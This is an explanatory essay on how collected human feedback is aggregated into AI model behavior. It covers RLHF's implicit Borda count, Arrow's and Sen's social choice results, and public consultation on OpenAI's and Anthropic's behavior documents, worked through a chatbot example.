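# What Information to Collect When Many People Guide an AI Model's Behavior

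## How people's guidance reaches a model, and what they can be asked

A large language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage its output can be repetitive or harmful. Developers train it further so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. Much of this further training relies on people to compare the model's answers or write principles that the answers should satisfy. These participants may be paid raters, survey respondents or members of an assembly. Whoever collects their guidance must decide beforehand what form it can take. Participants could choose between two answers, rank several, give a score out of ten, write a reason, or give a judgment they formed after discussion with others. The choice matters because any later method of combining people's views can use only the information that was collected.

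### Comparisons and written principles

One way people's guidance reaches a model is through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes. The developer shows a participant a prompt with two outputs and asks which is better. From many such answers the developer fits a reward model, usually a neural network, which gives higher scores to outputs that participants tended to prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that score well, using the reward model's scores instead of asking participants again. Some developers ask participants to rank or score several outputs instead of comparing two. A variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

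Developers rely on comparisons because people recognize acceptable behavior far more easily than they can define it (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). The other route is to have people define it anyway. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, the constitution, and a model applies them. The model repeatedly revises its own drafts, using one of the principles each time. A second model uses the principles to pick the better of two outputs, and its picks train a reward model just as human picks would.

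Constitutions have grown since then. Anthropic's earlier text was a short set of principles for automated feedback, while the 2026 version explains at length why its model Claude should behave in certain ways, as the California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on Claude's behavior and uses it at several stages of training. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, combines hard rules with defaults that users and developers can override. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it is written mainly for human readers, though the company also trains and evaluates its models against it.

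### Disagreement and Arrow's theorem

Suppose 100 participants rank three ways a chatbot could handle a sensitive request: answer fully (F), answer with cautions (C) or refuse (R). Fifty-five participants rank F first, C second and R last, and the other 45 rank them in the reverse order. These rankings don't show how strongly any participant prefers one option to another.

Standard RLHF assumes that the outputs have one true set of scores, which people report with some error. Under that assumption, a 55 to 45 split means the question was hard and the raters were noisy. But the two groups here want different things, so they would still disagree if they rated more carefully. The reward model must still give F, C and R one score each, so fitting it decides which group's preference is overridden. Halpern and colleagues stress that the training objective obscures this choice by making it look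 like a statistical estimate.

Writing principles does not avoid the problem. A principle such as "answer sensitive requests in full" splits the participants as before. All 100 might sign "be helpful and avoid harm", but whoever applies the phrase then has to settle the disagreement, and in constitutional AI that is a model. OpenAI similarly defends detailed rules by arguing that if the only written rule is "be helpful and safe", people have no text to argue over and the model makes the decisions.

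Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Its best-known result is the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. A finite group of people each rank at least three options, and a rule turns their rankings into a ranking for the group. Arrow asked for the following:

- The rule works for any rankings that people might hand in.
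- The group ranking is complete and transitive: it compares every pair of options, and if it puts X above Y and Y above Z, it puts X above Z.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y, whatever they think of other options. The usual name for this condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
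- No single person is a dictator, whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all of them.

Majority votes on each pair of options can fail to produce a ranking. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, here with the options renamed. Four rank them X, Y, Z; four X, Z, Y; nine Y, Z, X; four Z, X, Y; and two Z, Y, X. Majorities prefer X to Y (12 to 11), Y to Z (13 to 10), and Z to X (15 to 8), so the results form a cycle and give no ranking. Three respectable voting rules each resolve the cycle with a different winner.

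The usual response is to give up independence and let people's views of other options affect how the group orders X and Y. That leaves many usable rules, so the theorem does not rule out collective choice. Some sets of rankings also cause no difficulty. In the chatbot example, F beats both C and R by 55 to 45, and there is no circle. Arrow's conditions are demanding because one rule has to meet them for every possible set of rankings.

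### The voting rule inside reward learning

A reward model gives each output a number, so its ranking can never run in a circle. It has no dictator, it accepts any set of comparisons, and in the ideal case it ranks X above Y whenever everybody does. By Arrow's theorem, it must therefore violate independence. It does so through the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule.

With three options, the Borda count gives an option two points for each participant who ranks it first, one for each who ranks it second and none for each who ranks it last. F gets 110 points, C gets 100 and R gets 90. An equivalent method counts how often each option wins when every participant compares it with each of the others. F wins 110 of its 200 comparisons, or 55%, C wins 50% and R wins 45%.

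Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning, RLHF included, implicitly combines people's judgments by this rule. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof. Fix one prompt, and let P(y, z) be the share of participants who prefer output y to output z. The reward model assigns scores r(y) and r(z), and the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts them into a predicted share:

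σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If y wins more often in the data than the scores predict, on average over its opponents, raising r(y) improves the fit. If y wins less often than predicted, lowering r(y) does. At the best fit neither change helps, so for every output y:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z).

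The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, expressed as a win rate against a randomly drawn opponent, with a match against itself counted as half a win. The left-hand side is the same strictly increasing function of r(y) for every output, so one output has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

In the chatbot example, the equation gives rewards of about 0.13 for F, 0 for C and −0.13 for R. With these rewards, the model predicts that 53% of participants prefer F to C and 57% prefer F to R. The true share is 55% in both cases. The fit guarantees only that the average of the two predictions is correct.

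Small gaps in reward can still have large effects. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(βr), where r is the output's reward and β sets how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. If the chatbot starts out giving the three answers equally often and β is 10, after training it will answer fully about 75% of the time, answer with cautions 20% of the time, and refuse 5% of the time, even though refusing is the first choice of 45% of participants.

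Adding a near-copy of an existing answer shows the loss of independence. Let C* be a clumsier wording of the cautious answer, C, that all 100 participants rank just below C. With four options, each participant's ranking now gives three, two, one and zero points, from first place to last. F gets 165, R gets 135, C* gets 100 and C gets 200. C now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about F and C, and F is still the first choice of 55 participants. Conitzer and colleagues consider this weakness important for chatbots, because two candidate replies may quite often be nearly the same. The Borda count also favors options that most people find tolerable over options that a narrow majority loves and the rest dislike. Whether this is desirable depends on how acceptable bland answers are in a chatbot.

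The proof assumes that the developer knows the true share for every pair and that the reward model can give each output any score. Real data cover few pairs, and a neural network has to generalize from them. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, notes that developers may oversample long or controversial outputs, and that different groups of raters may judge different pairs. Either practice changes the effective voting rule. The chapter also raises the concern that people may not choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. That seems less serious for the ranking itself, since the proof doesn't assume they do.

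Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects deliberately make a more drastic departure, replacing the individual votes on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting the reward model. The result is another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. F still comes first in the example, but the data now show F beating R every time, and a vote of 55 to 45 looks the same as 100 to 0.

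### What makes an input worth asking for

Conitzer and colleagues propose three tests for the format of people's input. It should be natural to give, informative about people's preferences and values, and usable by developers to align a system. They give examples of formats that fail. Participants could easily sort a chatbot's responses alphabetically, and a program could easily process the result, but it would reveal nothing about what they value. Developers could use a ranking of neural networks, made by inspecting their internal weights, in training, but no ordinary person could produce one, and it would reveal nothing about anyone's values. Comments in an open text box are natural to give and informative, but developers could not use them with the methods available in 2024.

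Participants can approve or disapprove of a response, compare two, rank all or some of a set, or give an imprecise score such as "between 7 and 9". They can judge a single response, a whole conversation or a proposed principle. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting each person pick the format and having a language model translate the answers into a common form.

Whether an answer is usable depends on the technology available, and free text, once judged unusable, can now be used, though some information is lost. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which a reasoning model read participants' written justifications along with their rankings, then proposed changes to the Model Spec. Researchers who also read the material noticed some things the model had missed, such as how participants would want a chatbot to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent.

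All three tests concern whether an input is useful to the developer. Legitimacy is a separate question of whether the people affected by a decision could accept the input as a ground for it. Suppose the developer asked each participant how much they would pay per month for their preferred behavior, then chose the behavior with the larger total. This format does reasonably well on all three tests, since people are used to naming prices, the sums would indicate something about how much they care, and the amounts are easy to add up. But a participant with little money could object that wealth shouldn't determine how a chatbot treats everyone's sensitive requests. Conversely, a public meeting where anyone may speak for as long as they like might seem fair to everyone but give the developer nothing to train on.

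People can accept the basis for a decision without liking the outcome. The 45 participants who wanted a refusal may accept that they lost a fair count, but they would have a complaint about the count itself if they learned that the company had included only its heaviest users. Legitimacy is also different from popularity. Conitzer and colleagues expect broader input to bring broader buy-in, which is plausible, but people can also support a process because they do not know how it works.

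Collective control over a model depends only partly on the format of people's input. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that it also depends on who takes part, at which stages of development, and how their input influences the result. They observe that a small number of people currently make most of the consequential choices.

### Public input to the behavior documents of 2025 and 2026

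The leading laboratories' own accounts bear that observation out, though the companies differ in how widely they have asked.

OpenAI has run the largest exercises. While preparing the early 2025 Model Spec, it was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules, and it said it wanted much broader public input in future. The *Collective alignment* survey followed in August 2025. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, scored ready-made criteria and wrote their own. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model that OpenAI had told to apply the Spec. The model's earlier training on human preference data may have inflated this figure by pulling its reading of the Spec toward the participants' views.

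OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. It did not take the final wording back to the participants, and it conceded that a process with so many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy. In its 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI credits many changes to public feedback, but employees from across the company approve the final text. The revision of August 18, 2026 clarified, among other things, how models should treat teenagers, and the OpenAI *Model Release Notes* for that revision do not mention public input.

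Anthropic consulted more narrowly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks external reviewers. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the outside experts came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. In May 2026 Anthropic reported dialogues with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* expresses the hope that these talks "might inform" the constitution, wording that commits the company to little. Anthropic's one large public vote on principles, with about 1,000 Americans, was in 2023.

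Microsoft put a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* out for public consultation in September 2026, inviting comment from anyone. OpenAI, by contrast, recruited its participants and gave them all the same kind of task.

None of these companies describes a procedure that would bind it to the public's answer. Lawfare's article on Claude's constitution left open whether outside examiners would ever have real authority to amend the text. A September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters suggests that many Americans want more than consultation. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters of both parties want the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI development. The poll came from a new organization whose founder the AI industry had opposed in a race for Congress, and the same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they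 care about.

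## How the permitted information limits the possible rules

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only a ranking from each person. In *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen traces that limit to the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's had no scientific basis. Economists kept using each person's ranking but stopped comparing people's gains and losses. That left them with about as much information as ballots provide, even when they wanted to know how well a policy served people.

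From 1970 onward, Sen reintroduced information that had been excluded and worked out which rules became possible. Sen (1977) explains in *On Weights and Measures* that a condition on a rule may look like a principle of fairness or consistency, but it also makes some kind of information "inadmissible", because the result has to stay the same when only that information changes. A developer who decides what participants may report therefore also decides which rules can combine their reports.

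### Utility functions and the invariance requirement

A utility function assigns each option a number that represents how well off one person is under that option. A utility profile is a list of these functions, one for each person. A social welfare functional is a rule that turns any utility profile into one collective ordering of the options.

The earlier example had 100 participants and three ways of handling a sensitive request: answer fully (F), answer with cautions (C) or refuse (R). Suppose the participants' utilities are as follows.

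| | F | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 55 | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Each of the 45 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Sum over all 100 | 5,500 | 6,750 | 5,450 |
| Lowest utility | 0 | 40 | 50 |

The numbers fit the two groups' opposite rankings, but three familiar rules pick three different options. Majority voting picks F, as before. The utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's utilities, picks C. The worst-off rule, which ranks each option by the lowest utility anyone gets from it, picks R.

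Whether a developer may use the sum or the worst-off rule depends on what the numbers mean. The number for a desk's length depends on whether it is measured in centimeters or inches, and some features of a utility profile may likewise come only from the choice of scale. Sen addressed this with an invariance requirement. If two profiles contain the same permitted information, the functional must give the same collective ordering for both. One specifies the permitted information by listing the changes that can be made to the numbers without altering their meaning.

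Arrow's conditions carry over to functionals, except that independence now means that the collective order of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the main classes of information and the rules that meet Arrow's conditions in each. In the table, uᵢ is person i's utility function, and every multiplier a or aᵢ is positive.

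| Permitted information | Changes that must not affect the result | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, without comparison | Replace uᵢ with φᵢ(uᵢ), where φᵢ is any increasing function and may differ between people | None |
| Cardinal, without comparison | Replace uᵢ with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ may differ between people | None |
| Comparable levels | Replace uᵢ with φ(uᵢ), using the same increasing function for everyone | The worst-off rule and others that follow one position, such as the median |
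| Comparable units | Replace uᵢ with auᵢ + bᵢ, using the same a for everyone | The sum and weighted sums |
| Full comparability | Replace uᵢ with auᵢ + b, using the same a and b for everyone | The sum, the worst-off rule and some mixtures |

The more changes a class allows, the less the numbers mean and the fewer rules pass.

### Strength of preference on a private scale

Cardinal information without comparison includes how strongly each person feels, measured on that person's own scale. For example, it can record that each of the 55 loses four times as much going from C to R as from F to C. It does not include a way to convert one person's units into another's. Scores out of ten are this kind of information unless the developer assumes that a point means the same for every participant.

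Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when the rule can also use the sizes of differences within each person's scale. He wrote that "Cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons" (quoted in Baccelli, 2022, *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*). *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) explains that comparing the sizes of two such differences takes at least three options, but independence confines the rule to two options at a time. When there are only two numbers on a private scale, only their order has meaning.

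Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, give the algebra. Let a person have utility u at one option and a different utility v at another, and let φ be any increasing function. Set

a = (φ(v) − φ(u)) / (v − u) and b = φ(u) − au.

Then a is positive, au + b equals φ(u), and av + b equals φ(v). So on any single pair of options, scaling and shifting can produce every change that arbitrary stretching can. For example, the 45 have 0 at F and 40 at C. Dividing by 40 and adding 7 turns these into 7 and 8, and other choices of a and b give any other two numbers in the same order. A rule that has to give the same answer for all these pairs of numbers can use only the fact that the 45 prefer C to F, which was already in their rankings.

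The example shows what goes wrong if a developer adds the numbers anyway. Multiplying the 45 people's utilities by five gives them 0 at F, 200 at C and 300 at R. Going from F to C is still worth twice as much to them as going from C to R. But the sums become 5,500 for F, 13,950 for C and 16,250 for R, so R wins instead of C. The worst-off rule now picks C instead of R, because the lowest utilities become 0 at F, 90 at C and 50 at R. Majority voting still picks F, but it is excluded from the table because other preferences can make the majority's ranking circular.

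A developer who averages participants' scores has therefore assumed a common unit, even if nobody involved would put it that way.

There is an exception for people whose scales have a meaningful zero. Baccelli points out that if everyone's utilities are positive, and the only free choice is each person's unit, a rule can multiply utilities instead of adding them. Changing one person's unit then multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. This rule meets Arrow's other conditions without assuming that anyone's units or levels match anyone else's. The requirement is demanding, however, because each participant needs a natural zero that lies below every option. The 45, who have 0 at F, don't meet it.

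### Helping the worst-off needs comparable levels

Applying the worst-off rule to C requires knowing that a member of the 45, at 40, is worse off than a member of the 55, at 90. Knowing everyone's gains and losses isn't enough to compare levels between people.

Adding 100 to the utilities of each of the 45 gives them 100 at F, 140 at C and 160 at R. Every gain and loss stays the same, but the lowest utilities at F, C and R become 100, 90 and 50, so the worst-off rule now picks F instead of R. The class of comparable levels rules out such shifts by requiring the same increasing function for everyone's utilities. For example, squaring all the original numbers gives lowest utilities of 0, 1,600 and 2,500, and the rule still picks R.

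Roberts proved in 1980 that when levels are the only comparable information, any rule meeting Arrow's conditions must judge each option by the utility of a single person under it. The choice of person can depend on identity or on rank from best-off to worst-off. If the rule also treats people alike, only rank can matter. Such a rule could use the median person, which in the example favors F, where the median participant has 100 against 90 at C and 50 at R. Reaching the worst-off rule requires a further condition, that people with lower utility count at least as much as people with higher utility.

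These rules don't take into account how much each person gains or loses. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, gives the case of two people whose possible utilities are 3 and 2, 10 and 1, or 4 and 1. The worst-off rule ranks the first distribution above both of the others, although the better-off person would gain 7 by moving to the second and only 1 by moving to the third. The rule can't distinguish these two moves, because the same stretching of the scale, applied to both people, can turn 4 into 10 while leaving 1, 2 and 3 unchanged.

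The worst-off rule also ignores how many people are affected. C would still lose to R if one participant had 40 under C and the other 99 had 90. Sen considered a compromise that gives the worse-off person priority only when the choice affects exactly two people. He found that if the rule satisfies independence and works for every profile, this compromise entails giving the worse-off person priority over any number of people.

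### Adding needs comparable units

Ranking options by their sums depends only on how much each person gains or loses between them. If the choice moves from F to C, each of the 55 loses ten units, 550 in total, and each of the 45 gains forty, 1,800 in total. Where anyone's scale starts doesn't matter. Adding 100 to the 45's utilities raises every option's sum by 4,500, so C still comes first. Multiplying their utilities by five does matter, as the switch to R showed, so a developer who wants to add utilities must know that the two groups' units are the same size.

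Comparable utility levels are not enough to determine which option has the largest sum. Squaring every utility preserves all the facts about who is better off than whom, but it changes the sums to 550,000 for F, 517,500 for C and 299,500 for R, which makes F the winner.

According to Roberts, the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if units of utility can be compared between people and nothing else can, the rules that meet Arrow's conditions are weighted sums of people's utilities. If the rule must also treat people equally, the weights are equal and the rule is the ordinary sum, although other considerations may still decide between options whose sums tie. An argument for the utilitarian rule can therefore start from a claim about what people can know, without first assuming that happiness should be maximized.

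The same restriction leads to the best-known complaint against the rule. Sen imagines a person with a disability who gets half as much utility from any given income as someone else does. Maximizing the sum gives the disabled person less income, so that person has less money and also gets less utility from it. With comparable units alone, the rule can't account for the disadvantage, because its inputs don't include who is worse off.

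Comparable units also require knowing how much more some people have at stake than others, not only which people have more. Suppose a developer learns only that each of the 45 gains more from a move from F to C than each of the 55 loses. If each gain is 40 and each loss is 10, C has the larger sum. If each gain is 11 and each loss is still 10, the gains total 495 and the losses 550, so F has the larger sum. Roberts proves that a rule that used only the order of people's gains and losses between the two options at issue would have to add up the utilities of two people and disregard everybody else. Sen's framework avoids this because the utility numbers already reflect comparisons involving other options, which fix how much larger one gain is than another. In practice, a developer who wants to add utilities would have to ask participants about more than the two options in dispute.

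### Full and partial comparability

When both levels and units are comparable, the developer can use the sum, the worst-off rule or a mixture of the two. One mixture ranks options by average utility plus lowest utility. The scores are 55 for F, 107.5 for C and 104.5 for R, so C wins narrowly.

Some further conditions eliminate the mixtures. Robert Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978, for groups of at least three, that only two kinds of rule remain if the functional

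- treats people alike,
- prefers an option that makes someone better off and nobody worse off,
- takes no account of people who are indifferent among all the options, and
- does not always side with whoever will be best off anyway.

The theorem leaves two possible rules. One is a version of the worst-off rule that settles ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. The other is the sum, except perhaps in how it breaks ties. Blackorby and Bossert call the theorem "quite remarkable", and it is surprising that it excludes compromises between two rules that philosophers usually treat as opposites. The condition about indifferent people excludes many of the alternatives. For example, it excludes the average-plus-lowest rule because an indifferent person may be the worst-off and so affect the result.

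Even full comparability leaves out some things people care about. Roberts takes a society of two and supposes that utilities of 10 and 10 are as good as 8 and 14. Rescaling all the utilities together can't change the rule's ranking, so the rule must also count 10 and 10 as equal to 9 and 12, and to 6 and 18. It therefore can't give more weight to inequality as the gap widens. It also can't depend on whether everyone is miserable or thriving, because adding the same constant to all the utilities changes nothing that the rule may use.

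A shared meaning for zero can fill part of this gap, even where levels and units are not comparable. Suppose each participant's zero marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that ranks options by how few people each one leaves below the line and lets one person, chosen in advance, break ties. This rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. It is crude because it treats being slightly below the line the same as being far below it, but participants can probably draw such a line more easily than they can put an exact number on what they would gain.

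Exact comparison is often unnecessary. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) noted that earlier writers had considered only full comparability or none, and he worked out the cases in between. In one of his examples, which Roberts repeats, it is easy to accept that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, whatever the precise scale.

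In the chatbot example, let k be the number by which one must multiply the 45's utilities to express them in the same units as the 55's. The sums are then

- F: 5,500
- C: 4,950 + 1,800k
- R: 2,750 + 2,700k.

F has the largest sum if k is below about 0.31, R if k is above about 2.44, and C in between. Anyone confident that participants' units differ by no more than a factor of two can therefore put C first, but they cannot rank F against R, because that order flips when k is about 1.02. Sen's approach ranks two options only when every scale within the agreed range gives the same order, which leaves F and R unranked here but is enough to choose C as the winner.

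### Dropping independence instead

A rule can avoid Arrow's impossibility result without comparable utilities. The Borda count, the voting rule implicit in standard reward learning, needs only rankings and avoids the result by violating independence. Baccelli treats it as a standard counterexample to the once popular view that collective choice requires interpersonal comparisons. With cardinal information, rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them avoids the result in a similar way.

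Baccelli nevertheless thinks the older view was close to the truth. The Borda count does compare people, though not by their welfare, because it treats one step in one person's ranking as equal to one step in another's. Independence would forbid this, since the number of steps between two options depends on which other options lie between them. On this account, giving up independence is another way to allow comparisons between people.

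Roberts defends the step-counting by arguing that a utilitarian who knows only the rankings has no reason to expect any one step to be larger than any other, so counting them equally is a fair guess at the sum. In the example the guess is wrong. C has the highest sum, but the Borda count picks F because it gives the 55's step from C up to F, worth 10 units, the same weight as the 45's step from F up to C, worth 40.

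### Welfarism as a limit on information

Everything so far concerns information about utilities. A functional is welfarist if the collective ordering depends only on how well off each person is under each option. Sen points out that the sum, the worst-off rule and any mixture of the two are all welfarist.

Blackorby and Bossert show that three conditions are enough to make a functional welfarist, meaning that facts about the options can affect its ordering only through people's utilities. The functional must work for every utility profile, satisfy independence, and count two options as equally good whenever each person is equally well off under both.

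The sensitive request could take two forms with the same utilities as before, 100, 90 and 50 for each of the 55 and 0, 40 and 60 for each of the 45. In the first, the user asks for the facts about a sexually transmitted infection. The 55 want people to have this information, and the 45 find the subject distasteful. In the second, the user asks which infections a named neighbor has had. The 55 are curious, and the 45 are people whose own medical histories could be exposed by similar requests. A welfarist rule has to rank the options the same way in both cases. If it adds utilities, it picks C both times, so the chatbot discloses the neighbor's infections with some words of caution.

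Many people would say that the neighbor has a right to privacy and that disliking a subject doesn't give anyone a comparable right. This difference can affect the decision only if the rule uses information besides utilities, such as the rights at stake or the participants' reasons for their preferences.

Sen takes a similar case from the philosopher John Rawls, in which some people take pleasure in others having less liberty. A welfarist rule must weigh this pleasure like any other of the same intensity. Rawls held that it should not count at all, but Sen observes that giving it even slightly less weight than the enjoyment of food or work departs from welfarism. Reasons can also matter where well-being is not the issue. A woman may demand the same pay as the men in her job because she does the same work, regardless of how unhappy lower pay would make her.

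Blackorby and Bossert defend welfarism. They argue that liberty and autonomy matter because of what they contribute to people's lives, so the measure of well-being has to be broad enough to include that contribution. They could reply to the privacy case that exposure harms a person in ways that the numbers 0, 40 and 60 leave out, and that more accurate numbers would differ between the two requests. They also warn that a non-welfarist rule may recommend "empty gestures", changes that benefit nobody and perhaps harm some people.

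That warning counts against enforcing a right when its holder gains nothing from it. But the defense works only if utilities measure well-being in this broad sense. Blackorby and Bossert themselves do not assume that people's preferences match their well-being, and participants in a feedback exercise report preferences. So a developer can't count on ratings of chatbot answers to reflect whatever a right protects.

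Rules that take rights into account still need richer utility information. Roberts examines rules that combine the two, and he drops the requirement that the group follow a unanimous preference because it would often let utilities alone decide the outcome. If people supply only rankings, a rule that keeps independence, has no dictator and never counts support for an option against it must ignore people's preferences altogether. Under full comparability, a rule can account for rights by changing how much each person's utility counts. Tripling the weight of each of the 45 in the privacy case gives 5,500 for F, 10,350 for C and 10,850 for R, so the chatbot refuses.

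A direct trade-off requires still more information. Suppose the developer gives R a bonus of 1,400 for respecting privacy. R then beats C by 6,850 to 6,750. Multiplying all the utilities by ten, but not the bonus, makes C win by 67,500 to 55,900, although nobody's situation has changed. The bonus has a definite meaning only if the utilities have a fixed scale, which even full comparability does not provide.

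## The case for admitting rankings only

Adding up utilities and giving priority to the worst-off both require comparing one person's utility with another's. Ordinalists think a collective decision should avoid such comparisons and use only each person's ranking of the options.

### What choices cannot reveal

Lionel Robbins illustrated the problem in 1938 with an anecdote. An official in India tells a high-caste Brahmin that everybody's happiness counts equally, and the Brahmin replies that he is ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disliked the reply but knew of no observation that would refute it. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, provided economists admitted that this was an ethical assumption.

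In the 1951 book that contains his theorem, Kenneth Arrow argued for leaving out utility numbers because they aren't needed to describe how people behave, and because ways of comparing them rest on conflicting value judgments.

In the chatbot example, the cautious answer (C) has the highest total utility, but refusal (R) wins if we multiply by five the utilities of the 45 participants who want it. Those participants would make the same choices with either set of utilities, even between gambles, so their choices can't reveal the right multiplier.

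Rankings can't settle who is better off either. In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987), Arrow recalled hearing the economist John Hicks propose in the winter of 1946–47 that A is better off than B if both of them prefer A's goods to B's. Arrow objected that this definition can produce a cycle. Suppose Ann likes Cal's goods best, then her own, then Ben's. Ben likes Ann's best, then his own, then Cal's, and Cal likes Ben's best, then his own, then Ann's. By Hicks's definition, Ann is better off than Ben, Ben is better off than Cal, and Cal is better off than Ann.

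This shows that choices and rankings don't provide comparisons between people, not that such comparisons are meaningless. But a developer who adds up participants' scores has to supply the multiplier, and participants can't check whether it is right. They could reasonably object to that even if a correct multiplier exists.

Arrow himself softened his position. In a 1977 article he took seriously what he called extended sympathy, the judgment that it is better to be one person in one situation than another person in another. He remained reluctant because comparing people this way seemed to him to deny something about their autonomy. In a 2012 interview he was inclined to think that scoring options in three or four classes was probably the best system. Wikipedia's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* also quotes him playing down the theorem's practical reach: "All I proved is that all can work badly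 at times."

The same article reports that Arrow came to accept that his theorem does not apply to scoring systems. That is true if the rule takes the scores at face value, but Sen's extension of the theorem still applies if each participant's scores are meaningful only on their own scale.

### Equal votes

In an election, each voter has one vote, however much they care about the result. Ordinalists can defend this as fair in itself. Strong feeling may come from temperament or a recent campaign, and it doesn't show that a person has a stronger claim. If influence grew with intensity, calm people would have less say over a chatbot than excitable ones. Robbins's point about the Brahmin supports this defense, because if equality is an ethical assumption anyway, one can apply it directly to votes.

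However, equal votes don't require rankings. A developer could let participants score the options and then rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, so that everyone has the same range. In the example, each of the 55 gives 1 to the full answer (F), 0.8 to C and 0 to R, and each of the 45 gives 0 to F, 0.67 to C and 1 to R. C wins with a total of 74, against 55 for F and 45 for R.

An ordinalist could reply that this kind of equality depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the developer adds a fourth answer that the 45 find appalling, with a utility of −240 for each of them, and that the 55 like no better than R. The 45's scores for the other three answers are now close together, at 0.8, 0.93 and 1. F now beats C by 91 to 86, so adding an option that nobody wants has taken away much of the 45's influence. Majority votes between pairs of options avoid this problem, though the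 Borda count has a similar one.

### Comparing and scoring

The practical argument is that people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on each. Someone scoring out of ten has to decide what a seven means and stick to it for the whole session. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Marcus Pivato (2013) writes that getting a precise figure from every voter for every option is rarely feasible. He also cites evidence that people misjudge even their own past and present happiness.

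That evidence also counts against rankings, since people who misjudge what will suit them can put options in the wrong order. Pivato proves that random errors in scores cancel out across many people, which weakens the objection that scores are noisy. The practical case for rankings is strongest when the errors don't cancel, for example if one group habitually uses only the top of the scale.

### When majorities cannot form a cycle

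Rankings alone can still support a consistent majority decision if people's preferences are single-peaked, a condition the economist Duncan Black identified in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on a line so that each person has a favorite and, in each direction from it, likes options less the farther away they are. F, C and R form such a line, from least to most cautious, as long as nobody ranks C last.

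To see why this rules out cycles, suppose an odd number of voters are lined up from left to right by their favorites, and let M be the middle voter's favorite. The middle voter and everyone further left prefer M to any option on its right, and together they are a majority. By the same reasoning, a majority prefers M to any option on its left, so M beats every other option.

Preferences on any three of the options are still single-peaked, so one of the three beats the other two, and they can't form a cycle. Longer cycles are impossible too, because a longer cycle of majority contests always contains a cycle of three.

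The earlier example with 23 voters does have a cycle. Eleven of them rank X last, eight rank Y last and four rank Z last, so whichever option goes in the middle of the line, some voters rank it last. The same could happen with a chatbot if some people would accept a full answer or a plain refusal but resent being lectured, and so put C last.

When preferences are single-peaked, majority voting is guaranteed to give a consistent result, but that result may not have the most total utility. The 100 participants have single-peaked preferences, and the majority picks F even though C has the higher total utility.

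### Choosing by lottery when there is a cycle

If majorities form a cycle, any rule that picks one winner has to override a majority. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative, the maximal lottery, which gives each option a probability.

The 23 voters prefer X to Y by a margin of 1, Y to Z by 3, and Z to X by 7. To compare two lotteries, draw an option from each, note the margin by which voters prefer the first to the second, and average over all possible draws. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery has a positive average margin against it. It is enough to test it against each single option. Writing x, y and z for the probabilities of X, Y and Z, its average margins are:

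- against X, 7z − y, because it wins by 7 when it draws Z and loses by 1 when it draws Y;
- against Y, x − 3z;
- against Z, 3y − 7x.

None of these may be negative, so 7x ≤ 3y ≤ 21z ≤ 7x. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. So y = 7z and x = 3z, and the lottery picks X with probability 3/11, Y with 7/11 and Z with 1/11. Y gets the highest probability because the only option that beats it, X, loses heavily to Z.

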